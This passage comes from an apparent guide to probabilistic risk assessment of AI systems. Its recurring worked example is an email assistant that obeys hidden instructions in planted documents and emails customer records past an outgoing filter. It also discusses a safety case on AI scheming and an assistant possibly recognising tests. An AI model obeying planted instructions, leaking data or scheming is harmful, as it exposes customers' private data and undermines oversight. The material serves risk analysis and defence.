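Murray and colleagues built nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They measured AI capability with two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 security tasks. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached took part, all working on the same model, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight models, they estimated uplift by having a language model play five different experts.

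In seven of the nine models, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single quantity explained the increase. A quantity could contribute a lot in one model and very little in another, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also give a statistical reason. Some of the baseline ranges had long upper tails, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the mean. Similarly, if someone replaced the planted document's range with a tight one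 around 0.006, the mean would fall by about 40% even though the best guess stayed the same. Before concluding that a risk has changed, readers should therefore check whether the middle estimate moved or only the width of the range.

The uncertainty was very large. In the human experts' results for ransomware, a few very high values pulled the mean above the 75th percentile. For a lognormal distribution, this happens only when the top of the 90% range is at least 85 times the bottom. The experts' distributions also had heavier tails at higher levels of AI capability, as one would expect for systems that did not exist yet.

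Some of the answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline on the form, apparently without noticing it. Another gave the same answer at all five capability levels.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human experts', differing by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply, so if three quantities are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk from AI could differ by more than a factor of ten.

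The study also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not adapt. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using them to compare risks and set priorities. That seems right for comparisons within one risk model, such as which step of an attack AI helps most. Comparisons between the nine models are less reliable, because eight depend on simulated experts whose errors may differ from one scenario to the next.

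### Networks that test a threshold

SaferAI's method estimates the amount of damage, which a decision-maker can compare with a limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes putting the limit inside the model. The last variable in its Bayesian network would have states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and the network would calculate a probability for each. When analysts enter new evidence, such as a test result or a report of an attack, the network recalculates every probability.

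A small example shows the calculation. The company's limit is a 1% yearly chance of a leak. With the independent ranges above, there is about a 31% chance that the true figure is over the limit. Suppose a red team then tries for a week to get records out. The assessors think it would succeed 60% of the time if the assistant is over the limit and 20% of the time if it isn't. If the team succeeds, the probability that the assistant is over the limit becomes

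(0.31 × 0.6) / (0.31 × 0.6 + 0.69 × 0.2) ≈ 0.57

If the team fails, the same calculation gives about 0.18. The company could decide in advance to withdraw the assistant's permission to email outsiders whenever this probability exceeds, say, 50%.

A network can also represent a common cause directly. Suppose one planted document in five comes from a skilled attacker. The assistant obeys 60% of the skilled attackers' documents and 10% of the others, and the filter misses 30% of the skilled attackers' emails and 5% of the others. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.1, as before. But the chance that the assistant obeys and the filter also fails is now

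0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.04

This is twice the 0.02 that comes from multiplying the averages. With a 0.3 chance that someone plants a document, the yearly chance of a leak is 0.012, which is over the limit. The network can also be used to estimate the cause of a leak. Since skilled attackers account for 0.036 of the 0.04, there is a 90% chance that a skilled attacker caused any given leak.

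SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simpler ones. They include enough probabilities to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not enough to answer arbitrary questions, such as how success at one step changes the chance of success at another. The proposed threshold networks would make it possible to answer such questions, but would require many more estimates.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* presents Bayesian networks as better suited to scarce data than Monte Carlo simulation, which it describes as typically needing historical data. This overstates the difference, because SaferAI runs its simulations on expert judgement, and a network needs the same judgement to fill its probability tables. A network's real advantages are that it makes dependencies explicit and has a rule for updating probabilities on new evidence.

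So far the proposal includes only an illustrative network for phishing emails and does not calculate the probability of crossing a threshold. It acknowledges that no standard method exists for turning test results into the probabilities a network needs. It also treats what counts as intolerable as a question for society, which cannot be determined with a network. The company's 1% limit is easy to model because its managers chose it.

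### Language models as estimators

The case for simulated experts is mainly practical. With nine scenarios, about ten quantities in each, and five levels, each expert would have to give hundreds of answers, and very few people know both AI and crime well enough to do so. A language model can produce the answers in hours, with written reasons, and redo them whenever the evidence changes.

The five simulated experts in the cyber study were not independent, because all of them were Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different descriptions of a career and temperament. Their answers varied less than those of the human experts, and a second round did not improve them. If the model overestimates or underestimates how useful AI is to criminals, all five estimates will probably be off in the same direction, and averaging will not remove the error. The narrow spread could then give readers false confidence.

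The checks on accuracy are partly circular. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts, but neither set of estimates has been verified. They also report that two benchmarks of similar skills led to estimates within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows consistency, which a biased estimator can also have. When the subject is AI itself, the estimator may share blind spots with the systems it is assessing.

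The most prominent use of language models for this purpose is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute announced on 11 September in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). It shows the median forecast of four leading models, which update their forecasts weekly. At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches and gives a short rationale and its key sources.

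| AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | AIRO, September 2026 | Human expert panel, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The language models' forecasts here are more pessimistic than the human experts', but in the cyber study the models' estimates of the increase were smaller than the experts'. An assessor therefore cannot correct for the models' bias by always adjusting in one direction. The two groups also answered similar but not identical questions. The four models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), a fivefold spread that the median alone does not show.

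AIRO also has a version of SaferAI's fifth step. Each model forecasts the best score on an index of AI capability six months ahead, then forecasts the risk assuming that score is unusually high. Under this assumption, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

The argument for trusting such forecasts is that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark. This is good evidence for trusting forecasts on the kind of question ForecastBench can score, where the outcome is already known. It is much weaker evidence for trusting a forecast of a catastrophe by 2050, which nobody can score yet. Even a known outcome would hardly show whether 6% was a good estimate, because it would be a single result.

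Errors would do more harm if governments acted on the forecasts automatically. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes something close to this. AI evaluators would have read-only access to developers' code, training runs and research notes, and their forecasts of dangerous events would trigger regulation. This access would give the evaluators better evidence than web searches do, but they would still lack a record of past catastrophes.

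The company can avoid much of the problem by using language models to predict results it can soon check. It could ask a model to predict the results of next month's red-team test, compare the prediction with the actual results, and give the model's estimates more weight as its record improves. Murray and colleagues hope to do something similar by publishing predictions before studies that measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks.

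### When distributions are worth the effort

Bands are enough for sorting dozens of scenarios, and for any decision that would be the same across the whole range. A better mail filter that removes 70% of the expected loss would save $42,000 a year on the single-number estimate and about $71,000 on the independent distributions. If the filter costs $5,000 a year, the company should buy it on either estimate. If it costs $50,000, the purchase is justified only on the distributions, so the extra work of estimating them is worthwhile. The choice of method also matters for the 1% limit, because the single-number estimate of 0.006 is well below it and the mean of the distributions, 0.0102 before rounding, is just above it.

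Distributions are less useful when the experts know almost nothing. Suppose their 90% range for some unprecedented disaster runs from one in a million to one in a hundred, with a median of one in ten thousand. On a lognormal curve, the mean is about 40 times the median, and more than four fifths of it comes from values above one in a hundred. Those values are outside the range the experts gave, so the analyst's choice of curve largely determines the mean. Reporting the range and the reasons for it is more honest than quoting the mean.

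It makes sense for the company to score everything in bands first, then add a range to each step of the few scenarios that are close to a limit or affect an expensive decision. This takes minutes per scenario and needs only the triangle formula, provided that the assessors also work out the case where the errors are correlated. SaferAI's full procedure, with a panel of experts and a curve for every indicator, takes far more work. It suits a developer or regulator that will apply the same curves to a series of new models.

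## Recording evidence and assumptions and keeping the assessment current

The estimate of 0.006 for the planted document depends on an attacker, an AI model and a mail filter, and any of these can change within months. A colleague who takes over the assessment next year can tell whether the estimate still holds only if the team recorded its assumptions and the reasons for them. The PRA for AI workbook has an entry log for this, with an entry for each scenario and a set of fields about the system.

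### What the log has to hold

Wisakanto and colleagues require the following for every scenario.

| Field | What a reviewer cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| Starting aspect and steps of the pathway | Whether a step is missing, or a safeguard covers this route |
| Key assumptions and the grounds for them | Whether the estimate survives a change in the system |
| Quality and relevance of the evidence | Whether a figure comes from a thousand tests or a guess |
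| Known uncertainties and possible biases | In which direction the estimate is likely to be wrong |
| Severity and likelihood levels | Whether the risk level follows from the steps |
| Category of harm to society | Whether summaries by category include the scenario |
| Sensitivity to critical assumptions | Which assumption most needs another test |
| Reasons for any interaction between aspects or spread of harm | Whether the added harm is plausible |

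Ten more fields describe the assessment and the system. The company might fill them in like this:

| Field | Company's entry |
|---|---|
| Assessment date | 1 December 2026 |
| Team | Four people, with names and roles (lead, security, engineering, customer service) |
| Assessing organisation | The company's risk department |
| Time frame | One year |
| Assessment type code | AML-120-v0.9.1-alpha-T |
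| System name | Email assistant |
| Version | Assistant 2.3, running the supplier's model build of 14 October |
| Access level | Prompts and activity logs, but not the model's weights |
| Generational scope | This build only |
| System-level assumptions | Reads outside documents, can open 50,000 customers' records, can email any address, and has a filter on outgoing mail |

A recent review of a safety case published by Google DeepMind shows what happens when such information is missing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this one, DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External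 Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" might have meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The document did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold (over $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties). They also had no hazard log with causes and severity ratings, and no figure for the risk that remained after safeguards. They therefore spent part of their four person-months reconstructing information that a log would have contained. They nevertheless found the document unusually explicit for its field, and they were unsure whether DeepMind had used it to make a deployment decision.

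### One complete entry

This is a full entry for the planted document, with invented test results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Starts from autonomous data management. An outsider plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant retrieves it and emails customer records to the outsider. The outgoing checks miss the email. |
| Assumptions | A1: an attacker sends only one document. A2: the assistant obeys real documents as often as test documents. A3: the outgoing checks catch nine leaks in ten. A4: each leaked record costs $200. |
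| Grounds | A1: the mail logs show one such document in three years. A2: the test documents imitated real senders and subjects. A3: the checks caught 90 of 100 emails to which employees had attached records by mistake. A4: the insurer's estimate. |
| Quality of evidence | Planting: weak, a single event. Obeying: fair, 20 of 100 test documents. Checks: good for accidents, weak for attacks, since nobody tested disguised records. |
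| Uncertainties and biases | A skilled attacker would raise all three chances. One assessor helped design the filter. |
| Estimates | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, likelihood level 6. Loss of $10 million, severity level 1. Risk level 3. |
| Category of harm | None of the workbook's six categories fits. Custom category: customer privacy. |
| Sensitivity | If the checks catch only five leaks in ten: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, likelihood level 7, risk level 4. If the attacker sends ten documents: 0.055, risk level 4. If the assistant can open only 45,000 records: loss of $9 million, below the severity scale. |
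| Interaction and spread | The leak requires both outside documents and access to email. Adversarial exploitation applies, because attackers will look for wording that works. |

A3 is the weakest point because its evidence comes from employees' mistakes, not from attacks. A reviewer who saw only the final score of 3 couldn't notice this.

The entry also shows that the team only needs to learn whether the checks miss more or fewer than one leak in six, not the exact catch rate. With the other two chances fixed, a miss rate of one in six puts the result at 1% (0.3 × 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.01), which is both the company's limit and the edge of the likelihood band.

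### Who reads the three outputs

The workbook uses the finished entries to produce a report card, a tallied risk matrix and an output log. Wisakanto and colleagues intend these outputs for different needs but do not say who should read each one.

The report card suits the manager who approves the system. It shows the system information and the highest risk levels, and has separate columns for direct risks, interactions between aspects, and harm that spreads. A radar chart groups the results by six kinds of societal breakdown, such as critical infrastructure failure, or by categories chosen by whoever requested the assessment.

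The matrix is more useful to the person planning safeguards, who needs to know how many scenarios fall at each level. The output log is for reviewers and future assessors. PRA for AI describes it as a static version of the entry log, kept for reference and comparison.

The card shows only the highest risk levels, so a manager who reads only the card can miss progress. For example, eliminating nine of ten leak scenarios at risk level 3 changes the matrix but not the card.

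The card can also make a score look more certain than it is. Its system-level assumptions include the mail filter, but the nine-in-ten catch rate and the lack of a test with disguised records appear only in the log. The assessors could fix this with a note next to the score, such as "3, or 4 if the checks miss more than one disguised email in six".

### The case for declaring assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require AI developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests. A test in which a model fails to do something dangerous is reassuring only if the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, a model that fails the test task is also unable to do the dangerous task, and the evaluators have brought out everything the model can do.

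Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can learn what attackers know. They see no clear way to justify them for an AI system acting on its own, which might find ways to cause harm that no human has thought of. Predictions about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to stop development before the dangerous ability emerges.

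They propose that developers publish the list, that outside experts review it, and that development of high-risk systems stop if the justifications are inadequate. Since they believe many of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, a developer could fairly object that the rule amounts to a ban on some systems. It is harder to dispute their more modest principle that, unless the assumptions are justified, a test supports no conclusions about a model's abilities beyond the test itself. By that principle, the company's 90 catches out of 100 are evidence only about employees' mistakes.

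Developers do not always even list their assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety policy 50% on this criterion because the policy acknowledged that its safety cases would need many assumptions but did not list them.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that completing a documentation checklist does not show that a system suits the setting where people use it. It recommends that assessors ask which assumptions rule out other interpretations of the evidence. For example, the assistant may have ignored 80 of the 100 test documents because it resisted the instructions, recognised the test, or failed to open some of the files. Activity logs showing that it opened all 100 would rule out the last explanation. The entry should mention those logs and state that nothing yet rules out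 the possibility that the assistant recognised the test.

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted a tracking system that records the assumption behind each number in a risk model, the evidence for that assumption and the modellers' confidence in it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which is about the security of AI agents, similarly recommends attaching assumptions to the claims and evidence they support. This saves work when an assumption fails. Suppose ten entries use the nine-in-ten catch rate. If the assessors typed 0.1 into each, someone has to find and correct all ten. If each entry instead refers to the line for A3 in a shared register, the assessors only have to correct that line, and the register shows which scores to recalculate.

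### When to reassess

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* points out that an AI system has no "final version" to check. Wisakanto and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance what will trigger a new assessment and to name someone responsible for starting it. This should not be someone whose bonus depends on the system's launch.

| Trigger | How the owner finds out | What to redo |
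|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | Supplier's notice, or a new version number in the logs | The planted-document tests, and every entry that uses A2 |
| The assistant gets a new permission, such as creating shared links | The company's own change requests | The search for scenarios involving that permission |
| The outgoing checks miss too many test emails | Monthly test | Every entry that uses A3 |
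| Someone publishes a new way to hide instructions | Threat reports and incident databases | The test documents, then the first two steps |
| A year passes without any of these | Calendar | All assumptions |

Measurements can also act as triggers. The company's key risk indicator, the share of test documents that the assistant obeys, is now 20%. If it rose to a third, the yearly chance of a leak would reach 1%. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend key control indicators, which measure whether a safeguard is working. The obvious one here is the share of disguised test emails that the checks miss, with a limit of one in six.

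The number of test emails affects how far the owner can trust the alarm. Suppose the checks miss one disguised email in ten. If the company sends 20 test emails a week and raises the alarm at four misses, chance alone will set it off in about 13% of weeks, or about seven times a year. If it sends 100 a month and raises the alarm at 17 misses, a false alarm will occur about once in four years. The total amount of testing is similar, but with the monthly schedule the company may take up to a month to notice a real failure.

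Most participants in the workshop thought that new evidence should prompt updates, and that a fixed calendar alone should not. If a company reviews its assessments every December and a supplier changes the model in January, the assessment describes the wrong system for eleven months. If nothing changes during the year, the team repeats work unnecessarily. But relying only on new evidence is also risky, because someone has to notice it. A supplier may change a model without announcing it, and attackers won't announce new techniques. It is therefore sensible to also hold a yearly review to catch changes the team missed.

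The company can also test whether its triggers work. *Accountable partial understanding* proposes that auditors introduce changes, such as altered prompts, new tool permissions or missing monitoring data. They would then check whether the organisation identifies the affected claims and, if necessary, restricts what the system may do. For example, the company could give a test copy of the assistant permission to create shared links and measure how long the owner takes to hear about it.

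### Keeping versions and sharing them

The team should keep every output log and note the reason for each changed estimate, because an estimate can change even when the system hasn't. Suppose the December log gives a 0.006 chance of a leak and the June log gives 0.03. If a new model obeys five times as many planted documents, the assistant has become more dangerous. If instead the company has tested the checks with disguised records for the first time and found that they miss half, the chance was already 0.03 in December. To distinguish a change in the system from a change in the evidence, the team can rescore the old version of the assistant using the new evidence. It should also rescore the old version if a new version of the workbook changes the scoring tables.

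A complete log is also useful to attackers. From the entry above, they would learn that nobody has tested the filter against disguised records. Barnett and Thiergart would exempt from publication anything that alerts malicious actors to new threats. The workshop participants supported sharing general findings widely but details only with trusted technical bodies. Some suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and less likely to apply elsewhere.

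The company's public copy could include the general type of scenario, the risk level, the model version and the date. An auditor or a major customer could see the probabilities and test results under a confidentiality agreement. Only the security team needs the wording of the documents that fooled the assistant.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state when they are withholding evidence, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted outside reviewers see it where possible. Otherwise, readers cannot tell a confidential test from one that never happened. Fear of lawsuits may still keep companies quiet, so workshop participants also suggested legal protection for those that disclose a risk before fixing it.

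### From the log to a safety case

Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish a risk assessment, which is an evaluation of how inherently risky a system is, from a safety case, which is an argument for why it is safe. If the company wanted a safety case for the claim that the assistant has less than a 1% chance a year of leaking customer records, it would have to show that it has found the main routes to a leak, that their combined chance is below 1%, that the safeguards work as assumed, and that someone will notice if any of this changes.

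The log supplies evidence for each part of the argument: the scenarios and the reasons for ending the search, the estimates, the test results, and the assumptions to monitor. It does not complete the argument, because the estimate of 0.006 covers only one route and the list of routes is probably incomplete.

A failed assumption also affects the two differently. If the checks catch only five leaks in ten, the assessors change 0.006 to 0.03 and leave the rest of the log as it is. In the safety case, the same finding makes the main claim false, and any approval that relied on it should lapse. Wisakanto and colleagues consider this brittleness a weakness of safety cases, since one faulty step can undermine the whole argument. It is also an advantage for a manager who has to decide when to switch the assistant off.

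Writing the log before the safety case can expose a faulty premise early. DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans. As a counterexample, Barrett and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment. A team that had already written a scenario for an ordinary bad update would have had reason to doubt the premise.

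A safety case can in turn supply the evidence for an argument from inability in the log. It should also state when it stops applying. DeepMind limited its own safety case to "immediate successors" within four months. Barrett and colleagues considered this limit too informal because it had no measurable criterion.

Some engineers go further and update the safety argument while the system is running. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes earlier work on these dynamic safety cases, in which counts from operation revise the starting probabilities. Suppose the company's assessors treat their 100 tests with undisguised records as equivalent to only ten tests with disguised ones, including one miss. If the checks then miss six of 20 disguised emails, the estimated miss rate becomes (1 + 6)/(10 + 20), or 23%. The yearly chance of a leak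 becomes 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.23, or about 1.4%, so the claim that it is less than 1% no longer holds.

Under a simpler approach in the same literature, any breach of a safety indicator refutes the claim linked to it. With the weekly test of 20 emails, the company would then have to withdraw a sound claim about seven times a year. Revising the probability avoids most of these withdrawals, but the assessors have to justify how much weight they gave the old tests. If they had counted all 100 in full, the same six misses would have raised the miss rate only from 10% to 13%, and the company would have kept the claim.

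## Whether different assessors reach the same result

The company's log records how one team arrived at a 0.006 chance of a leak. Before managers compare that figure with one for another product, they need to know how much it depends on which team did the assessment. Engineers in nuclear and chemical safety have studied this since the 1980s by giving several teams the same plant to assess. The teams' estimates often differed by a factor of a hundred or more.

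### Agreement, stability and accuracy

Agreement means that different assessors give the same scenario the same score. Stability means that one assessor would give it the same score again months later if nothing had changed. Accuracy means that the score matches the real risk.

Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, use essay marking to explain the difference between consistent and accurate assessments. Two teachers may think equally well of an essay, yet one gives it a 7 and the other an 8. Without a clear rule for turning opinions into marks, a teacher may also mark the same essay differently the next time. A marking scheme can reduce both problems, but checking whether the marks reflect how well the student knows the subject takes a separate measure, such as an exam.

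A risk template can raise agreement among assessors by giving them a shared assumption, even if that assumption is wrong. For example, if all the assessors follow instructions to assume that the outgoing checks catch nine leaks in ten, they will all estimate a yearly chance of about 0.006 and choose likelihood level 6. If the checks catch only half of the disguised emails, the chance is 0.03, which is level 7, and the assessors are all wrong by the same amount.

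### Teams that assessed the same plant

*Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four exercises of this kind that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised. They covered system reliability, common-cause failures, human error, and event sequences. In the common-cause exercise, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987).

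The exercise on human error is the most useful for AI assessors, because human error is also hard to count and analysts have to rely heavily on judgement. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part. In one task, they estimated how often staff would make mistakes while testing and maintaining a reactor's feedwater equipment. The organisers removed sources of disagreement in stages.

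| Phase | What the organisers gave every team | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same documents, procedures and video of the task | Teams split up the task so differently that comparison was virtually impossible |
| 2 | The same two errors to estimate, the same assumptions and the same two main methods | A wide spread |
| 3 | One precisely defined error, with everything done except the numbers | A smaller spread, but still considerable |

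Boring and colleagues recount that many estimates still differed by several orders of magnitude after the organisers had removed the differences in modelling. One of the methods, THERP, is built around tables of error rates. Some teams used different tables, and others chose different rows from the same table. The PRA for AI workbook also relies on tables, so its users could make different choices in the same way.

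Another result shows why agreement can mislead. Estimates from THERP and the other main method, SLIM, were often close, partly because teams had used THERP figures to set the scale for SLIM. The match was therefore not independent confirmation of the estimates.

The organisers of the exercise also compared single numbers without error ranges, so some of the teams may have disagreed less than it seemed, and nobody checked the estimates against real error rates. But error ranges might not have helped much. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) mentions an early exercise on systems reliability in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams. A second panel's best guess could easily fall outside the range of 0.0011 to 0.033 that the company's experts gave for the chance of a leak.

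Lauridsen and colleagues describe a later exercise, from 1998 to 2001, in which seven teams assessed one ammonia storage plant. The teams had the same documents, visited the site and saw the answers to one another's questions. Six of them estimated how often each accident would happen. The last column here shows where their lowest and highest estimates would fall on the workbook's likelihood scale.

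| Accident | Lowest estimate per year | Highest estimate per year | Ratio | Likelihood levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm that unloads a truck breaks or comes loose | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 480 | 14,000 | 2 and 6 |
| A ship's tank ruptures | 1 in 4.3 million | 1 in 18,000 | 248 | 2 and 4 |
| A pressurised tank ruptures | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 77,000 | 33 | 2 and 4 |
| A ten-inch pipe breaks | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 220,000 | 6 | 2 and 3 |

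Much of the disagreement came from ordinary choices, such as which database to use, which number to take from it, and what length of pipe to count. Two teams seem to have started from the same failure rate for the unloading arm but got results about 30 times apart. One assumed 20 eight-hour deliveries a year, and the other assumed ten, with the truck on site for 45 minutes each time. The company's assessors disagreed in the same way when they first guessed how often planted documents arrive.

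The teams also disagreed about severity. They calculated how far ammonia from a ruptured ship's tank would spread before its concentration fell to a set limit, and their answers ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

The six teams agreed much better about how the accidents ranked by likelihood. They were nearly unanimous about the most likely accidents and fully agreed on the least likely. The seventh team counted how many safeguards would have to fail before each accident and reached a completely different ranking. Its method ignored how strong each safeguard was, so a mail filter that misses half of all leaks would count the same as one that misses one in a thousand.

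A manager can therefore trust the order of a team's list more than the levels the team assigned. It is reasonable to fix the top item first, but much less reasonable to conclude that one product is safer than another because its team reported a 3 and the other's reported a 4.

### Checking estimates against what happened

A few researchers have tested accuracy. Boring and colleagues describe an experiment in which the reliability researcher Kirwan gave 30 analysts descriptions of 30 tasks. The true error rate was known from plant records or simulators for all but one task. Each analyst used one of three methods, with ten analysts per method. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate.

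This is a fairly good result for human error, but it would be poor on the workbook's scale, where an error of more than a factor of ten shifts the likelihood by at least one level. The tasks were also routine, such as maintenance, and did not include the difficult diagnoses that operators must make in an accident.

Zimolong's experiment showed nearly the opposite pattern from the ammonia exercise. Forty-eight people ran a simulated factory under 12 sets of conditions, and judges estimated how the conditions would affect the operators' errors. One method gave an overall error rate of 3.7%, close to the actual 2.9%. But the judges' ranking of the 12 sets correlated only 0.38 with the actual ranking. They expected workload to matter most, but motivation and the amount of information mattered more. The judges were not experts, so the result is limited evidence about professional assessors.

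The largest test took place at a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (HRA stands for human reliability analysis) compared the predictions of 13 teams with the performance of 14 crews of licensed operators. The people who analysed the crews' performance didn't know the predictions, and the people who reviewed the predictions didn't yet know how the crews had performed.

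Some scenarios had an easy and a hard version. In one scenario, crews had to find and isolate a leaking steam generator. All 14 crews succeeded in the easy version, but seven failed in the hard one, where one of the added difficulties was the absence of the radiation readings that would normally point to the leak. Many assessment teams underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest tasks. One team put it at 0.025 for a task that every crew failed, because it assumed that crews would understand the situation once they had opened the right procedure.

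No method gave consistently high or low estimates, so a company can't make its assessment safe just by choosing a method with a reputation for caution.

Nearly every team at Halden used a different method, so nobody could tell whether the methods or the people caused the disagreement. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up at a US training simulator that addressed this by comparing nine teams. Two teams used each of four methods, and the ninth used a hybrid.

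For most tasks, estimates from teams using the same method differed by about a factor of ten or less. Sharing a method brought the teams' estimates closer together, but many teams still underestimated the hardest task, which all four crews failed. The teams also agreed on which task was easiest but gave it very different probabilities, apparently because the field had no common starting value for a task under good conditions.

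Even these tests reveal little about rare failures. If ten crews attempt a task and none fails, NRC calculates a 90% range of 0.02% to 17% for the true failure rate. This problem is worse for AI assessors estimating the risk of catastrophes. Agreement is much easier to measure than accuracy, so people will be tempted to measure it instead.

### What to expect from the workbook

The workbook's defined bands, reference examples and written assumptions address several of the problems in the nuclear and chemical exercises. This gives reason to hope that assessors will agree, but whether they do has to be measured. Anyone comparing report cards from two teams should first ask for a measured agreement figure. The US results suggest allowing for a difference of at least one likelihood level when no figure is available, and the ammonia exercise suggests the gap can be much larger.

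AI assessors also have less shared practice to draw on than nuclear analysts. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, and list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one obstacle.

Sorting estimates into likelihood levels adds some disagreement. Each level spans a factor of ten, so a factor of three covers about 48% of a level's width on a logarithmic scale. Two assessors whose estimates differ by a factor of three will therefore choose different levels about half the time, and two whose estimates differ by a factor of ten always will. A team should compare the probabilities as well as the levels, so that it doesn't mistake a small difference near the edge of a level for a serious dispute.

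### Words for probability

In the ammonia exercise, teams meant different things by a "likely event" or a "catastrophic event", and several changed their category definitions from one project to the next. Lauridsen and colleagues warn that such labels can cause misunderstandings among experts as well as with the public. The exercise didn't test the effect of wording separately, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement wording caused.

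The effect can grow quickly in a chain of steps. Suppose two assessors both call each step of the planted-document scenario "unlikely", but one means 20% and the other 5%. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives 0.008 for the first assessor and 0.000125 for the second, which differ by a factor of 64.

Numbered bands solve this for the final score, but assessors can still interpret words such as "rarely" or "weak evidence" differently elsewhere in the log. A count is usually better, because "one such document in three years" leaves much less room for interpretation than "attacks are rare".

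### Learning how wrong one's estimates are

An assessor is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches the results, so that about nine in ten of their 90% ranges contain the true value. The analysts in Kirwan's study correctly judged their own accuracy in only 23% of cases, and they were overconfident about as often as underconfident. Asking assessors how sure they are is therefore no substitute for checking their accuracy.

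Feedback may improve assessors' predictions. At Halden, one team predicted the second set of scenarios better after seeing its results on the first. NRC mentions learning as a possible reason but gives more weight to a change in the team's analysis, which now included the time crews need to understand the situation. Liao and colleagues suggest that lessons from Halden improved the US predictions, although the US teams could also visit the plant and interview its staff. Neither study separated the effect of feedback from these other changes.

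The company can easily give its assessors practice. Each month, before the test results come in, they could write down 90% ranges for the share of planted documents the assistant will obey, the share of disguised emails the checks will miss, and similar figures. If an assessor is well calibrated, about 18 of 20 such ranges should contain the result, and 15 or fewer would do so by chance only about 4% of the time.

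Suppose an assessor gives 90% ranges for 20 practice questions and only ten contain the true answer. The ranges are really 50% ranges, and if the uncertainty is lognormal, they need to be about 2.4 times as wide on the logarithmic scale. A range that extended a factor of 3 either way should extend a factor of about 15 either way. This correction is most useful for the steps of a scenario that resemble the practice questions, and it may not carry over to events that no test can reproduce.

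### The recalibration protocol

When the assessors' separate estimates differ, Wisakanto and colleagues have them compare their reasons and then record the highest well-justified estimate.

Suppose three assessors put the yearly chance of a leak at 0.0006, 0.006 and 0.06. A team could combine these figures in several ways.

| Rule | Result | Likelihood level | Expected yearly loss at $10 million a leak | What the rule assumes |
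|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean: multiply the three and take the cube root | 0.006 | 6 | $60,000 | Errors are factors, and an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low |
| Arithmetic mean: add the three and divide by three | 0.022 | 7 | $220,000 | Each assessor is equally likely to be the one who is right |
| Maximum | 0.06 | 7 | $600,000 | An underestimate does more harm than an overestimate, and discussion has removed the unfounded estimates |

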